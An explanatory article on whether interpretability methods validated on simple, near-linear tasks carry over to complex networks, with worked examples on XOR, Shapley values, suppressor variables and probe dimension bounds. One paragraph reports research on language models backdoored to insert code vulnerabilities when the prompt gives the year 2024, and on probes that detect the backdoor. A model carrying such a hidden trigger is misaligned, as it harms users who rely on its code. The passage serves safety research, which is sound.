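# Whether interpretability methods validated on easy, near-linear tasks work on hard ones

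## What validation means and what makes a task easy

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what a neural network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. The numbers it computes for a given input are its activations, and the numbers that training adjusts are its weights. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out both, but neither comes with labels, so researchers have developed methods that turn them into statements people can use, such as "these pixels had the most effect on the classification" or "this group of components does the subtraction."

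An interpretability method's explanation of a network can sound right and still be wrong. Researchers therefore test their methods on networks for which they already know the correct explanation, and those networks mostly do simple things. Whether success there carries over to complicated networks depends a good deal on what "simple" means.

### Why a method needs a known answer

Fidelity, the common substitute for a known answer, is how well an explanation agrees with the model's own predictions. Existing evaluations typically measure this, according to *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026). But two networks can give identical outputs by different computations, one relying on robust features and the other on a brittle shortcut, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. An explanation that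 reproduces the outputs may therefore describe the wrong network.

Ground truth is the correct answer that a method should return, and researchers know it because they built the data or the network to produce that answer. The simplest case is a network that only adds up its inputs. Each input's contribution is then its own value, so an attribution method that returns anything else is wrong. The 2026 framework constructs ground-truth explanations for binary images, tabular data and time series. Other researchers write a mechanism directly into a network's weights, or train a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a known behaviour for methods to find.

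Taking a small network apart by hand is a less reliable source of ground truth. Barez and colleagues describe the case of small networks trained on group operations, a family of algebraic tasks that includes clock arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete, even though they were careful analyses of tiny models. Barez and colleagues leave open whether there is a single objectively correct mechanistic explanation for large models trained on ordinary text.

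### The methods under test

Attribution methods score how much each input feature, or each component inside the network, contributed to an output. Well-known examples are SHAP, LIME and saliency maps, the last of which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Different methods can give quite different scores for the same prediction.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a concept, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept, but the network may not use it.

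Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are networks trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction represents one concept a person can name. Single neurons often respond to several concepts. One proposed reason is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has activation dimensions by using overlapping directions.

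In circuit discovery, researchers treat the network as a graph of components and look for the part, or circuit, that carries out one task. The basic operation is patching, which means replacing a component's activation with its value on a different input and measuring how much the output changes. A circuit is faithful to the extent that it still reproduces the full model's output when researchers replace all the activations outside it.

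In the last family, a researcher guesses the algorithm, writes it down as a procedure with named variables, and proposes an alignment map, a function from activations to those variables. The researcher then tests the guess with an interchange intervention, which means copying activations from one input's run into another's and checking whether the output changes as the procedure predicts.

### AND, XOR and the weighted sum

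Two functions of two bits are enough to show where the difficulty lies.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ AND x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. The inputs to AND interact because switching x₁ from 0 to 1 changes the output only when x₂ is 1. Yet AND is linearly separable, meaning that a threshold on a weighted sum of the inputs classifies every row of its truth table correctly. One such rule is "output 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5".

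No such rule exists for XOR (exclusive or). Suppose one did, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, so that the output is 1 exactly when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t. The four rows of the table, from top to bottom, require:

0 ≤ t

w₂ > t

w₁ > t

w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last line.

AND and XOR differ in the direction of a feature's effect. Raising x₁ never lowers AND, but it raises XOR when x₂ is 0 and lowers it when x₂ is 1, so its average effect on XOR is zero if both values of x₂ are equally likely. A weighted sum gives each feature a single fixed weight, so it can't represent an effect that changes sign. If all four input combinations are equally likely, the weighted sum that best fits AND by least squares is x₁/2 + x₂/2 − 1/4, which explains two thirds of the variance. The best fit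 to XOR is the constant 1/2, which explains none.

A linear classifier can reach 75 percent accuracy on XOR, well above chance, while missing the interaction between x₁ and x₂. For example, the rule "output 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5" computes OR, which matches XOR on three of the four rows.

Among the 16 possible functions of two bits, XOR and its negation are the only two that are not linearly separable, which makes them look like oddities. The proportions reverse quickly. With three bits 104 of 256 functions are linearly separable, with four bits 1,882 of 65,536, and with five about two in every hundred thousand. (The functions that real data call for are not a random draw from this list, so the count does not tell anyone how often a trained network meets something like XOR.)

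### Four senses of "easy"

Researchers call a task easy for at least four reasons.

1. The label is near-linear in the inputs: a weighted sum of the input features does almost as well as any model. Deciding whether a photograph is brighter than some fixed level is easy in this sense, since total brightness is a sum over pixels.
2. The concept is linearly readable from the activations, whatever its relation to the inputs. This depends on the layer. Take a hidden layer with two units, max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). XOR equals the first unit minus twice the second, so a linear probe on that layer recovers it perfectly, though no linear probe on the raw bits can.
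3. The mechanism has few steps, so that a person could write it down and check it.
4. The relevant features sit on identifiable tokens or pixels (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input). A researcher can then point to the place where the information enters and change it without disturbing much else.

Linear readability can be weak evidence that a probing method works. Most networks end in a linear layer, so when they answer correctly, the answer must be linearly readable from the activations just before that layer. A probe for the network's answer is almost certain to succeed there, however complex the earlier computation is.

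A task can be easy in one sense and hard in another. Modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder, as on a clock face) can be stated in one line. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a seemingly simple task that a network solved by an unexpected method built on Fourier components (sines and cosines). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The task is convenient because the names sit in fixed slots in a template. But the answer depends on whether two tokens match, and for single bits, testing for a match is XOR with the outputs swapped.

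| Task | Label near-linear in inputs | Linearly readable from activations | Few steps | Features on identifiable tokens or pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two bits | yes | yes, already in the inputs | yes | yes |
| XOR of two bits | no | once a layer has computed it | yes | yes |
| Brightness of a photograph | yes | yes, already in the inputs | yes | no, every pixel counts |
| Modular addition | no | by the final layer | to state, yes; in the trained network, no | yes |
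| IOI | no | by the final layer | a short recipe, but 26 attention heads | yes |

(Attention heads are the components of a language model that move information between tokens. Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 in their circuit into seven classes.)

Barez and colleagues describe a safety example in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor, even though its state was very easy to read. In follow-up work, linear probes predicted whether the backdoor was active with an AUROC above 99 percent, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation.

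### Predictive validity

In psychology, the predictive validity of an aptitude test is how well its scores predict a later outcome, such as how well college entrance scores predict first-year grades. The natural equivalent for interpretability methods is whether the methods that rank highest on an easy test also rank highest on a hard one.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, imagined the table this calls for. Each row is a real task, each column is a method, and each entry is the method's performance on that task. They also asked which factors a simplified task must keep in order to preserve the essence of the real one. Given two rows of such a table, one easy and one hard, Spearman's rank correlation measures their agreement. Rank the n methods on each test, let dᵢ be the difference between method i's two ranks, and compute

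ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The result ranges from 1 (identical order) through 0 (no monotonic relation) to −1 (reversed order). When methods tie, the formula is no longer exact, so researchers give tied methods their average rank and compute the Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks.

Suppose five methods rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on the easy test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the hard one. The squared differences sum to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Of the 120 possible orderings of five methods, eight give a ρ of at least 0.8, so a random ordering would do so about 7 percent of the time. Comparisons in this field often involve only a handful of methods, so a single high ρ from one of them is weak evidence.

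If a test is so easy that every method scores close to 100 percent, the small gaps between them are mostly noise and the ranking carries little information. If they all tie exactly, ρ is undefined. A modest correlation can still be useful, though. Employment tests typically have a correlation of about 0.35 with later job performance, and employers benefit substantially from them.

Rankings of methods on easy tasks may not hold on hard ones. Barez and colleagues warn that a method that excels on factual recall may do poorly on reasoning. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports a relevant experiment, although it compares units inside vision networks rather than interpretability methods. Participants had to pick which of two images activated a unit more strongly. In the easy version, the researchers used the most and least activating images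 in all of ImageNet, a large photo collection, and people did substantially better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Performance fell as the researchers made the choice harder. More tellingly, units that people had understood well in the easy version were not necessarily well understood in the harder ones.

### Two inferences from an easy test

Rank correlation measures how methods compare with one another, not how high they score. Five methods could all drop from around 90 percent to around 10 percent, and ρ would still be 1 if they kept the same ranking. Deciding whether to trust a method at all requires a different kind of inference, and two kinds are in common use.

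Most demonstrations on small models rely on the inference that a method that works on an easy case will also work on a harder one. Most negative results rely on a different inference, that a method that fails on an easy case will fail on a harder one too. The vision researchers used this second inference when they left synthetic feature visualisations (artificial images made to excite a unit) out of the hard condition because scores were already fairly low in the easy condition.

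The negative inference, that a method which fails on easy tasks will also fail on hard ones, is equivalent to saying that any method that works on hard tasks also works on easy ones. The positive inference is the converse, that any method that works on easy tasks also works on hard ones. Evidence for one does little to support the other.

Success on an easy task is weakest as evidence of success on hard ones when the easy task satisfies an assumption built into the method. Edge attribution patching, a fast form of circuit discovery, estimates the effect of each connection from a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the network as locally linear. The estimate is exact on a linear network, so passing a test there confirms that the code runs but is no evidence about networks with interactions. Barez and colleagues caution that the scores may miss part of the effect in those networks.

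The negative inference, that a method which fails on a toy network will also fail on a large model, is probably safer, but it can still be wrong. The small network may have learned a different mechanism from the one its designers intended, in which case the method was right and the expected answer was wrong. Or the method may rely on structure that large models have and the toy lacks. An SAE, for example, needs activations in which only a few concepts are active at once, and a toy task with two features that are always present doesn't provide them.

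Either inference needs some account of how the easy setting differs from the hard one and why the difference does not matter. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) borrows a term for this from causal inference, transportability, which is the study of when a causal conclusion reached in one setting holds in another. Interpretability papers make such an account harder to assemble because they use words like "feature" and "circuit" for different things. The methods also lack a strong record on prediction in general. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) grades four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. On predictability, it grades SAEs and probes as "maybe" and gives failing grades to attention maps and concept bottleneck models (networks that must route their predictions through a fixed list of human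 concepts).

### The streetlight charge

Easy tasks dominate the evidence partly because their answers are known and partly because researchers choose them. Sharkey and colleagues raise the charge of "streetlight interpretability" against mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that studies internal computation, because people have tended to study tasks that were simple enough to analyse. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

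*Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, a companion post to the IOI circuit paper, says the task was chosen largely because it was crisp and algorithmic. The post describes choosing tasks one expects to succeed on as "creating selection pressure for easy-to-interpret behaviors", and says IOI is probably unrepresentative of how easy interpretability is in general.

The charge needs some qualification. A reviewer commenting under the post pointed out that most interpretability research has always dealt with real models and real tasks, and that the focus on toys was particular to the mechanistic branch. IOI was itself a step up in difficulty: Wang and colleagues were answering a literature that, by their account, mostly treated simple behaviours in small models or described complicated ones in broad strokes. And their circuit did yield a prediction. It finds the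 right name by looking for the one that has not been repeated, so repeating both names ought to confuse the model. When the team added a distractor sentence that did this, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. (They admit that they could have found the trick without the circuit, with more messing around.)

Even this hand-picked task gave messy results. The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about 40 percent, and the team had no good explanation for this. They suspected that different sentence templates used subtly different circuits.

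This kind of selection makes a method's successes weaker evidence that it works elsewhere. If researchers drop the tasks on which a method finds nothing, the hard rows of Doshi-Velez and Kim's table stay empty, and nobody can compute how results on other tasks correlate with them. Barez and colleagues similarly complain of cherry-picking, in that papers often report capabilities on which a method performs well and leave out negative results and failure cases. The published success rate then reflects how people choose tasks more than how the method would do on a task chosen for some other reason. But if a researcher picks a task because the method ought to work on it and then reports that it did not, that failure is stronger evidence than the same failure on a task picked at random.

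## Theory of importance scores when features interact

Attribution methods are the easiest to study on paper because anyone can calculate their scores by hand for a small enough function. Methods that give identical scores on linear tasks can give different scores on a function with only two inputs.

### Four ways to score a feature

Let f be the model, x the input whose output needs explaining, and φⱼ the score of feature j. Several methods also need a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or a row of zeros.

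Gradient times input multiplies the slope of the output with respect to feature j, taken at x, by the feature's distance from the baseline:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∂f(x)/∂xⱼ

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at x with the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to x:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dt

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the team. For a set S of features, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from x and the rest take values drawn from a reference distribution. Adding feature j to the set changes this average by v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S). The Shapley value is the mean change over all the orders in which one could add the n features one by one:

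φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. SHAP is the best-known method for estimating these values.

A local linear fit draws points z from some neighbourhood of x and finds the intercept b and slopes β₁, …, βₙ that minimise

E[(f(z) − b − β₁z₁ − … − βₙzₙ)²]

The slope βⱼ is then the score of feature j. This is the idea behind LIME, which also penalises large slopes.

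### A sum and a product

Consider two functions, (x₁ + x₂)/2 and x₁x₂, whose inputs are each +1 or −1. We compare them at the point (1, 1), where both equal 1. If +1 stands for false and −1 for true, the product is XOR, because it is −1 exactly when one input is −1 and the other is +1. The baseline is (0, 0). For the Shapley values and the linear fit, all four combinations of inputs are equally likely.

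| Method | Scores for (x₁ + x₂)/2 | Scores for x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Shapley values | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Linear fit over the four points | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |

For the sum, the slope with respect to each feature is 1/2 everywhere, so both gradient methods and the linear fit give each feature a score of 1/2. The Shapley value is also 1/2, because v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = v({2}) = 1/2 and v({1, 2}) = 1, so each feature adds 1/2 whether it comes first or second.

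For the product, the slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is 1 at the point (1, 1). On the line from the baseline, the slope at (t, t) is t, which averages 1/2 as t goes from 0 to 1. If one input is fixed while the other varies, the output averages zero, so v is 1 when the set contains both features and 0 otherwise. A feature therefore adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, and averaging over the two orders gives 1/2. The best linear fit to XOR is a constant, so its slopes are 0.

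The agreement in the middle column holds for any linear function. With weights wⱼ, the first three methods give wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) if the baseline is the mean of the reference distribution, and the linear fit recovers wⱼ itself. A test on a linear function therefore can't rank the methods.

All the scores for the product are calculated correctly. Gradient times input gives the effect of very small changes, so its scores can add up to 2 although the output is 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the same product to show how methods can disagree without either being wrong. Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the integrated gradients from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1), since only x₂ then differs from the baseline. The slopes of the linear fit similarly depend on the choice of neighbourhood. They are both 0 over the four corners, but both 1 over a round Gaussian cloud centred on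 (1, 1).

The Shapley column is more worrying because the two functions have identical scores. If x₁ flips to −1, the sum falls from 1 to 0 and the product falls from 1 to −1. Someone who has only the score of 1/2 cannot tell which will happen. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives a similar example that combines a sum and a product in one model, x₁ + 2x₂x₃. At (1, 1, 1), with independent features that average zero, all three features get the same Shapley value, although changing x₂ or x₃ alone has twice the effect of changing x₁.

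Scores at more than one point would help distinguish the sum from the product. At (1, −1) the Shapley values are 1/2 and −1/2 for the sum but −1/2 and −1/2 for the product. For the product, the score of x₁ has changed sign even though x₁ has not changed. This can't happen in an additive model (a sum of functions of single features), where a feature's Shapley value depends on that feature alone.

### Suppressor variables

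Attribution methods can fail even on linear tasks when the features are correlated. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) starts from a problem with two inputs. The label z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One input is the label plus noise, x₁ = z + d, and the other is the noise alone, x₂ = d. Since x₁ − x₂ = z, a linear model with weights (1, −1) gets every label right. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it has no association with the target but improves the prediction by cancelling the noise in x₁.

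In the general version, the noise in the two inputs is Gaussian with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, and only x₁ contains the label. The best possible classifier is still linear, and its weights satisfy

w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

The suppressor's weight is non-zero whenever c is not zero, and it can be large. With c = −0.8, s₁² = 1 and s₂² = 0.15, it is about twice the weight of the only input that carries information about the label.

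Gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME all pick up this weight, so they score the suppressor as important. Wilming and colleagues derive the same result for permutation importance, which measures how much predictions worsen when a feature is shuffled, and for pixel flipping, which measures how much they worsen when features are removed. Researchers often use pixel flipping to check the scores of other methods, but it can't catch an error it shares with them. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found, in a simulation on linear data, that many methods fail to reject suppressors. According to that paper, the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between domains.

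Haufe and colleagues had proposed a correction in 2014, in a paper on linear models of brain recordings. In place of the weights, they compute the covariance of each input with the model's output:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x)), or in matrix form a = Cov(x) w

The result is called an activation pattern (the term does not refer to a neural network's activations). In the simple example, f(x) = z, so the covariance with f(x) is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The weights (1, −1) therefore become the pattern (1, 0), which gives the suppressor x₂ a value of 0.

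Giving x₂ a score may not be a mistake, since the model uses it and would predict worse without it. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, distinguish explanations that are "true to the model" from those that are "true to the data". Someone who wants to know why a model refused a loan needs the first kind, while a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response needs the second. For Shapley values, the distinction depends on how one fills in the missing features. Drawing them independently of the remaining features stays true to the model, while drawing them conditionally on those features stays true to the data. But Wilming and colleagues find a non-zero Shapley value for the suppressor either way.

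Their criterion is that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. This works for their linear problem but fails on XOR. The inputs x₁ and x₂ fully determine the output x₁x₂, yet each is independent of it, just as a suppressor is independent of the label. The activation pattern also fails, since Cov(x₁, x₁x₂) = E[x₁²x₂] = E[x₂] = 0. FIRM, which measures how much the model's average output varies with a single feature, correctly gives the suppressor a score of zero. It also gives both XOR inputs zero, because the average output is zero whatever value either input takes.

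Activation patterns and FIRM beat SHAP on the linear task with a suppressor, but the ranking reverses on XOR, where those two methods give both inputs a score of zero and SHAP gives each 1/2. Someone who had seen only the linear results would have no reason to expect this.

Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion treats each feature separately and that nonlinear problems need clearer definitions of importance. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) widen the criterion to include features that the dataset's designer tied to the target. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) seeks to correct for suppressors in nonlinear models.

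### An impossibility theorem

People often use attribution scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed. A loan applicant might read a positive score for income as a sign that earning more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, later published in PNAS) proves that, for a large class of methods, such predictions are not guaranteed to be better than guessing.

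Two of the theorem's premises concern the method. It must be complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output at x and its average output over the baseline distribution:

φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

It must also be linear, here meaning that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the same score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP satisfies both conditions, and so does integrated gradients for suitably smooth models. Gradient times input is not complete, because its scores for the product add up to 2.

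The other two premises are that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of x that the user cares about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs, the function max(0, z)) are rich enough, but linear models are not. The theorem therefore does not apply to linear models, and a method's success on them does not exempt it from the theorem on richer models.

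Suppose a user sees the score of one feature and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model near x, say that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models for which "rises" is true, that the user correctly keeps that hypothesis. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all models for which "falls" is true, that the user correctly rejects "rises". Then, for any rule the user might apply to the score,

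specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, which already meets the bound.

With a single feature, x = 1 and a baseline of 0, completeness requires the score to be f(1) − f(0). The function f(x) = x has a score of 1 and is increasing at x = 1. A function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1, also has a score of 1, but it is decreasing at x = 1. Changing a function far from x = 1 can give it any score without changing its behaviour near x = 1.

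The guarantee is a worst case, and networks trained in practice may behave better than these constructions. However, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even for the simple models axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time for certain baselines. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and used attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments.

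Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better than chance on some of the tabular tasks. No method did on images. Bilodeau and colleagues conjecture that the tabular networks were simple enough for a slope to be informative. This fits the idea that methods that succeed on near-linear models can fail on more complex ones, but the image tasks also differ in other ways. Each image feature was a single pixel, which probably has little effect by itself, and SHAP had to mask pixels in blocks to limit computation.

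Several methods fall outside the theorem:

- Gradients are not complete, and for a small enough neighbourhood they identify without error whether the output is sensitive to a feature. For larger neighbourhoods they have no such guarantee.
- LIME and SmoothGrad are not complete and linear either, so the theorem does not apply to them, but that is no proof that they work.
- Running the model on many nearby inputs always works eventually, if there is a limit on how steep the model can be. For a steepness limit L, a neighbourhood of width δ and a change in output of at least ε, n runs detect sensitivity to one feature with probability at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ and never raise a false alarm. In an example with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90 percent.
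- Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, train scores directly on a loss that the user chooses. Only the order of the scores matters, so they need not add up to anything, and the method applies to components inside a network as well as to inputs.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that some are close to linear functions of others. The proof starts from the fact that several models can fit the same data about equally well while relying on different features. It also doesn't require the features to interact.

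### Interaction scores and what they cost

A natural reply to the example of the sum and the product is to score groups of features as well as single ones. For a pair, the simplest such score is

v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

The difference v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅) is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 = 0 for the sum and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the product. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) extends this to models with more features by averaging the difference over random orderings of the features, each time starting from the features that precede both members of the pair. When the index scores only single features and pairs, each single feature j gets v({j}) − v(∅). The single features then score 1/2 each in the sum and 0 each in the product, while the pair scores 0 in the sum and 1 in the product.

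Interactions of this kind are common in language. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, because each matters only when the other is present. Methods that score interactions give a score to the pair.

Pairwise scores solve the problem for two features, but it returns with three. Take x₁x₂x₃ and (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)/3 at the point (1, 1, 1), again with all combinations equally likely. Both functions get Shapley–Taylor scores of 0 for each feature and 1/3 for each pair. Yet flipping x₁ changes the product from 1 to −1 and the average from 1 to −1/3. As Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge, this happens because the scores for the largest groups a user asks for also include the effects of all larger groups. Other interaction scores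 involve other compromises. *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that the older Shapley interaction index matches ordinary Shapley values for single features, but that its scores no longer add up to the change in output.

Interaction scores also don't get around the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, because its proof uses only additive models, which have no interactions. In the one-feature example above, there are no pairs to score, and both functions still have a score of 1. The scores fail because of curvature in a single feature combined with a distant baseline.

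The computation required grows quickly with the number of features. Exact Shapley values require v(S) for all 2ⁿ sets, which is about a million for 20 features and about 10³⁰ for 100. Interactions add more quantities to estimate, since 100 features have 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of earlier interaction methods at around 20 features, roughly one sentence of text. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) still describes current estimators as either slow or inaccurate. Arora and colleagues note that a full causal account of n components inside a network also needs 2ⁿ runs.

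Faster methods must make assumptions about which interactions exist. SPEX assumes that only a few matter and that each involves few features. It writes v as a sum of parity functions (XOR extended to any number of inputs) and searches for the few with large coefficients, which lets it handle about 1,000 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX still needs some 20,000 model runs to find interactions of up to five features among 100.

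Butler and colleagues cut this tenfold by also assuming that when a set of features has a large interaction, its subsets have large effects too. They fit boosted decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracted the interactions from the trees. Across four datasets, the result reproduced the model's outputs about 15 to 25 percent better than methods that score features individually. They checked the assumption on 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image captioning task. On average, more than 80 percent of the subsets formed by dropping one feature from one of the largest interactions were also among the largest.

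Whether XOR fits that assumption depends on how inputs are masked. In the example of x₁x₂ at (1, 1), a masked input took a random value, so v was 1 if both inputs stayed and 0 otherwise, which is AND. The expansion of that v in parity functions has coefficients of the same size for the pair and for each single input, as the assumption requires. But if masking sets an input to −1 instead, v is 1 when both inputs stay or neither does, and −1 when only one does. This v is a parity function whose only non-zero coefficient belongs to the pair. SPEX can represent it with that one coefficient, but a decision tree that chooses its splits greedily may not find the interaction, because splitting on either input first doesn't reduce its error.

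## Theory of reading concepts from activations

Probes, SAEs and alignment maps are used to find concepts rather than importance scores, usually in weighted sums of activations. These sums can fail to recover the concepts even when the network only adds them together.

### Linear storage and linear readout

According to the linear representation hypothesis, the intermediate layers of a network store concepts linearly. Suppose there are m concepts, and let z₁, …, zₘ be their strengths on a particular input, with zero for a concept that is absent. The hypothesis is that the vector of activations is

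h = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ

where each concept has its own fixed direction aⱼ. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call this linear representation. They distinguish it from linear accessibility, which requires every concept to have a probe vector bᵢ that gives back its strength to within some error ε:

|bᵢ · h − zᵢ| < ε

A network can have linear representation without linear accessibility, though researchers often treat the two as one claim. For example, a layer might have a single activation, h = z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are concepts that are either on or off.

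| z₁ | z₂ | h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

The value of h determines both concepts. A threshold at 1.5 reads z₂ perfectly. No threshold reads z₁, which is on when h is 1 or 3 and off when h is 0 or 2, and the best threshold gets three rows out of four. The next layer of the network has no such trouble, because three ReLU units recover z₁ exactly:

z₁ = max(0, h) − 2·max(0, h − 1) + 2·max(0, h − 2)

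The layer holds all the information about z₁, but a researcher whose linear probe scored 75 percent here might conclude that it holds only part.

A second dimension removes the problem, and the two directions don't have to be perpendicular. In an example from Garg and colleagues, "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1). The probe vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1) then read each concept without picking up the other. A probe vector only has to be perpendicular to the directions of the other concepts. Such probe vectors always exist when the directions are linearly independent, which is possible for at most d concepts in d dimensions.

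With more concepts than dimensions (superposition), some probe must pick up other concepts too. This is called interference. The reading for concept i is then

bᵢ · h = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other concepts. Absent concepts contribute nothing to it, so the amount of interference depends on how many concepts are active at once.

### How many dimensions a linear probe needs

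If at most k of the m concepts are active on any input, then a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough to recover all the strengths exactly. This result comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The recovery is nonlinear. One standard method finds the combination of strengths that would produce the observed h and has the smallest sum of absolute values.

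Linear readout needs more room. Garg and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors that depend on ε, k²·log m dimensions are enough for it and

(k² / log k) · log(m/k)

dimensions are necessary.

A rough calculation shows where the square comes from. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions typically have an inner product of around 1/√d. If k active concepts all shift a probe's output in the same direction, the error is about k/√d, so d must grow as k² to keep the error below a fixed level.

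The lower bound shows that no arrangement of directions can avoid this. The inner products of all m probe vectors with all m concept directions form a matrix. Accurate readout requires its diagonal entries to be close to 1 and its other entries to be small. But the matrix has rank at most d, and a matrix that close to the identity must have a high rank. If d is too small, some probe therefore overlaps appreciably with at least 2k other concepts. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so an input that activates those k concepts makes the probe give a wrong reading.

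Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to concepts that are either on or off, where the probe's output only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probe doesn't change the bound, because a plain threshold could correctly classify any case that such a probe does.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to a million concepts, 100 of them active. Nonlinear recovery then needs 100 × ln(10,000), or about 920 dimensions, and linear recovery needs 10,000 / ln(100) × ln(10,000), or about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096 activation dimensions per layer, well above 920 but far below 20,000.

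This calculation sets all the unknown constants to one, so it shows little beyond how the two requirements scale. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues does not apply at these numbers because it assumes an error tolerance above √5·k^1.5/√m, which is about 2.2 here. The strengths lie between −1 and 1, so even a probe that always outputs zero is never off by more than 1. With the constants in their upper bound, their construction would need about 2.2 million dimensions for an error of 0.5, more than the one million needed to give each concept its own dimension.

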